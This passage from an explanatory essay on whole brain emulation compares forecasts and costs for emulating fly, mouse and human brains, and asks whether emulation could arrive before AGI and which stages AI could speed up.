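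Eon Systems is far more optimistic and wants to emulate a mouse brain within two years. TechYes' *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* calls this target "ambitious", which is a generous description. In March 2026, when the company was raising money, its co-founder Alexander Wissner-Gross said people would be able to move their minds to the cloud in 5 to 10 years (TBPN Digest, *Dr. Alex Wissner-Gross on the first multi-behavior fruit fly brain upload*, 2026).

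| Forecaster | Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Human before 2050, if electrical models are enough | Undecided |
| Dalrymple, 2011 | Worm by 2014 (76%) or 2020 (99.8%) | Wrong |
| *Whole Brain Emulation*, 2011 | Human in hundreds of years | Undecided |
| Schons, 2026 | Fly or fish in 2029–2034, mouse in the 2030s, human in the late 2040s or well after | Undecided |
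| Eon Systems, 2026 | Mouse by 2028 | Undecided |
| Wissner-Gross, 2026 | Human between 2031 and 2036 | Undecided |

These forecasts will be hard to judge because most do not define success. When a reader asked Dalrymple what would count as complete, he declined to write rules for deciding. Zanichelli and colleagues list minimum requirements for an emulation: nearly all the neurons, accurate wiring, different cell types, at least a simple model of each neuron, and a time step short enough to capture spikes. The 2024 fly model already meets most of these, so by 2034 someone could announce a fly emulation that does not learn and fails most tests of behaviour.

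A 2021 follow-up to the worm essay, also titled *Whole Brain Emulation*, quotes a stricter test. Experimenters would train two groups of worms to respond differently to the same stimulus, then scan and simulate both. Each simulated worm should respond as its original did and be able to learn in a similar way.

The mouse forecast looks hard to meet by recording alone. Schons estimates that recording a whole mouse brain would take 14 billion measurements a second. The best current method records a million neurons 20 times a second, or about 20 million measurements, so the rate would have to rise 700-fold. According to the 2025 summary, recording capacity has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that pace, the increase would take around 40 years. Schons's figures for the 1980s, five cells recorded 200 times a second, imply faster growth of about twelvefold per decade, but the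 increase would still take 26 years. A mouse emulation in the 2030s would therefore almost certainly depend on inferring what most neurons do from their structure and molecules.

Mapping a mouse brain has become more realistic. A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging would cost $200–300 million and human proofreading $7–21 billion, and that the work could take 17 years. Schons now thinks a map could take five years and cost about $100 million, although elsewhere in the essay he says the low hundreds of millions. A US National Institutes of Health programme has a slower schedule, aiming to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. That schedule would leave only a few years to map a mouse brain, then build and test a model of it, before the end of the 2030s.

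A first human map would cost about $100 billion if Schons simply scaled up the price of a mouse map. He forecasts tens of billions for a whole human emulation, so he must be assuming that mapping will become much cheaper. The 2025 summary lists an end-to-end worm project among those costing $10 million or more.

*Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that a Stanford University initiative will begin with five years of data collection, and that scientists plan to use the data to train a "digital twin" of the human brain. The article also reports doubts about the project's usefulness and feasibility. The result may be a simulation rather than an emulation, so the project could succeed without bringing emulation any closer.

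### Whether emulation could come before advanced AI

In 2011 the economist Robin Hanson thought whole brain emulation was the most likely route to artificial intelligence. Researchers now tend to expect other methods to produce the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a memo on the online forum LessWrong, makes the case in detail. Its author expects AGI within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10, whereas the earliest serious forecasts put human emulation in the 2040s. Those forecasts are mostly for a generic brain with fixed synapses, which might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form memories.

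The comparison is less clear for small animals, because Schons's range for emulating a fly or fish, 2029 to 2034, overlaps with the memo's most likely period for AGI, 2031 to 2036. Scientists could plausibly emulate a fly before AGI arrives and still be decades from emulating a person.

The memo also estimates how long human emulation would take if AGI already existed and money were plentiful:

| Stage | Estimated time |
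|---|---|
| Learning how neurons respond and change | 3–12 months |
| Scanning, emulating and checking a mouse | 2–4 months |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months |

These stages mostly have to happen in order, because a mouse test means little until researchers have rules for mouse neurons, and a failed human scan would destroy the brain. Together they take 7 to 20 months. The author thinks they could easily take more than a year.

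Even that looks optimistic in light of the worm and the fly. The memo allows for one or two rounds of mouse tests, but the zebrafish team needed hundreds of attempts to get one good data set. Nobody has worked out all the rules governing how even one type of neuron changes. The memo treats the number of measurements this would take as unknown, and gives costs of about $100 million for a million measurements and $5–10 billion for 100 million. Checking whether an emulation learns normally over several months could also take several months, unless the emulation runs faster than a living brain.

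Eon Systems' *Announcement* (2026) takes the opposite view of emulation's importance, arguing that uploaded people could run faster than real time and keep up with AI. The memo estimates that a human emulation would run at no more than about five times normal speed and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Even if emulations could run much faster, they would first have to exist, and Eon's announcement offers little evidence that they will.

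More money might bring the date forward. Dalrymple has proposed a crash programme to upload humans. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion that included Sandberg, the organiser considered the idea "huge if true". The memo's author agrees that spending on the scale of the AI industry could shift the dates, but doubts that anyone will spend so much before AGI. The field is so small that hiring and training people would take years. The author estimates that if AGI arrives first, an extra $100 million spent now would bring human emulation forward by only about a week, because AI would quickly redo most of the earlier work.

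Emulation research could also speed up AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that researchers would learn to copy some of the brain's abilities long before they could copy a whole brain, and that AI developers could use those partial results. One reader generally agreed but considered mapping the wiring of whole brains beneficial. The memo's very rough estimate is that $100 million of emulation research would speed up AI by only about a day, because neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI progress. A single important discovery about how brains learn could make that estimate far too low.

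### Which stages AI can shorten

AI has already made the biggest difference to mapping. PATHFINDER, a neuron-tracing program from Google Research, cuts human proofreading about 80-fold, according to Schons. That would reduce the Wellcome Trust's estimate of proofreading costs for a mouse from $7–21 billion to roughly $90–260 million, about the same as the cost of imaging. The program learned from thousands of neurons that people had checked, and it rejects joins that would give a neuron an implausible shape.

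The rest of the mapping work is mostly physical. Technicians still have to preserve, slice, stain and image the tissue, and by the memo's estimate the chemical steps alone would take several weeks, however good the software became. Imaging a human brain with current electron microscopes would take about 190,000 years of microscope time. Expansion microscopy with faster optics might cut this to 16,000 years, but nobody has yet combined that speed with the necessary resolution. AI could help design such a microscope, and a well-funded programme could run thousands of them at once.

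Fitting is already quick compared with the other stages. In 2026, for example, Asis and Muñoz Arias both extended existing fly models without new experiments on animals. AI could make such work faster and do some of the programming that OpenWorm has lacked people to do. But most of the problems these modellers ran into, such as missing gap junctions and wrongly classified neurons, require better measurements.

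AI will probably save less time on functional data. Software can identify neurons in a moving worm, or choose the next neuron to stimulate so that each experiment reveals as much as possible. It cannot make an animal grow up faster or let a worm survive more hours under a laser. Laboratory-grown neurons also need one to three months to mature before an experiment can begin. If laboratory work takes $T_{lab}$ years and computer work $T_{comp}$, and AI makes the computer work $s$ times faster, the new total is

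$$T_{new} = T_{lab} + \frac{T_{comp}}{s}$$

If a project needs ten years of laboratory work and five of computer work, making the computer work ten times faster reduces the total from 15 years to 10.5. Further improvements in software could not bring the total below ten years unless they also reduced the number of experiments. Schons similarly doubts that AI's gains will multiply across a process with dozens of interdependent steps.

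Simulating molecules might eventually replace some experiments. The memo's author estimates that deriving a synapse's rules this way currently costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement as growing and testing real neurons. In a 2025 study, simulating ten seconds of a few chemical reactions at one contact point took about ten days on one supercomputer node. Better algorithms could greatly reduce the cost, and AI is well suited to finding them.

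An AI that could infer what neurons do from their structure and molecules would save the most time. Training it would require activity, wiring and molecular data from the whole brain of a single animal, and nobody has yet collected all three.
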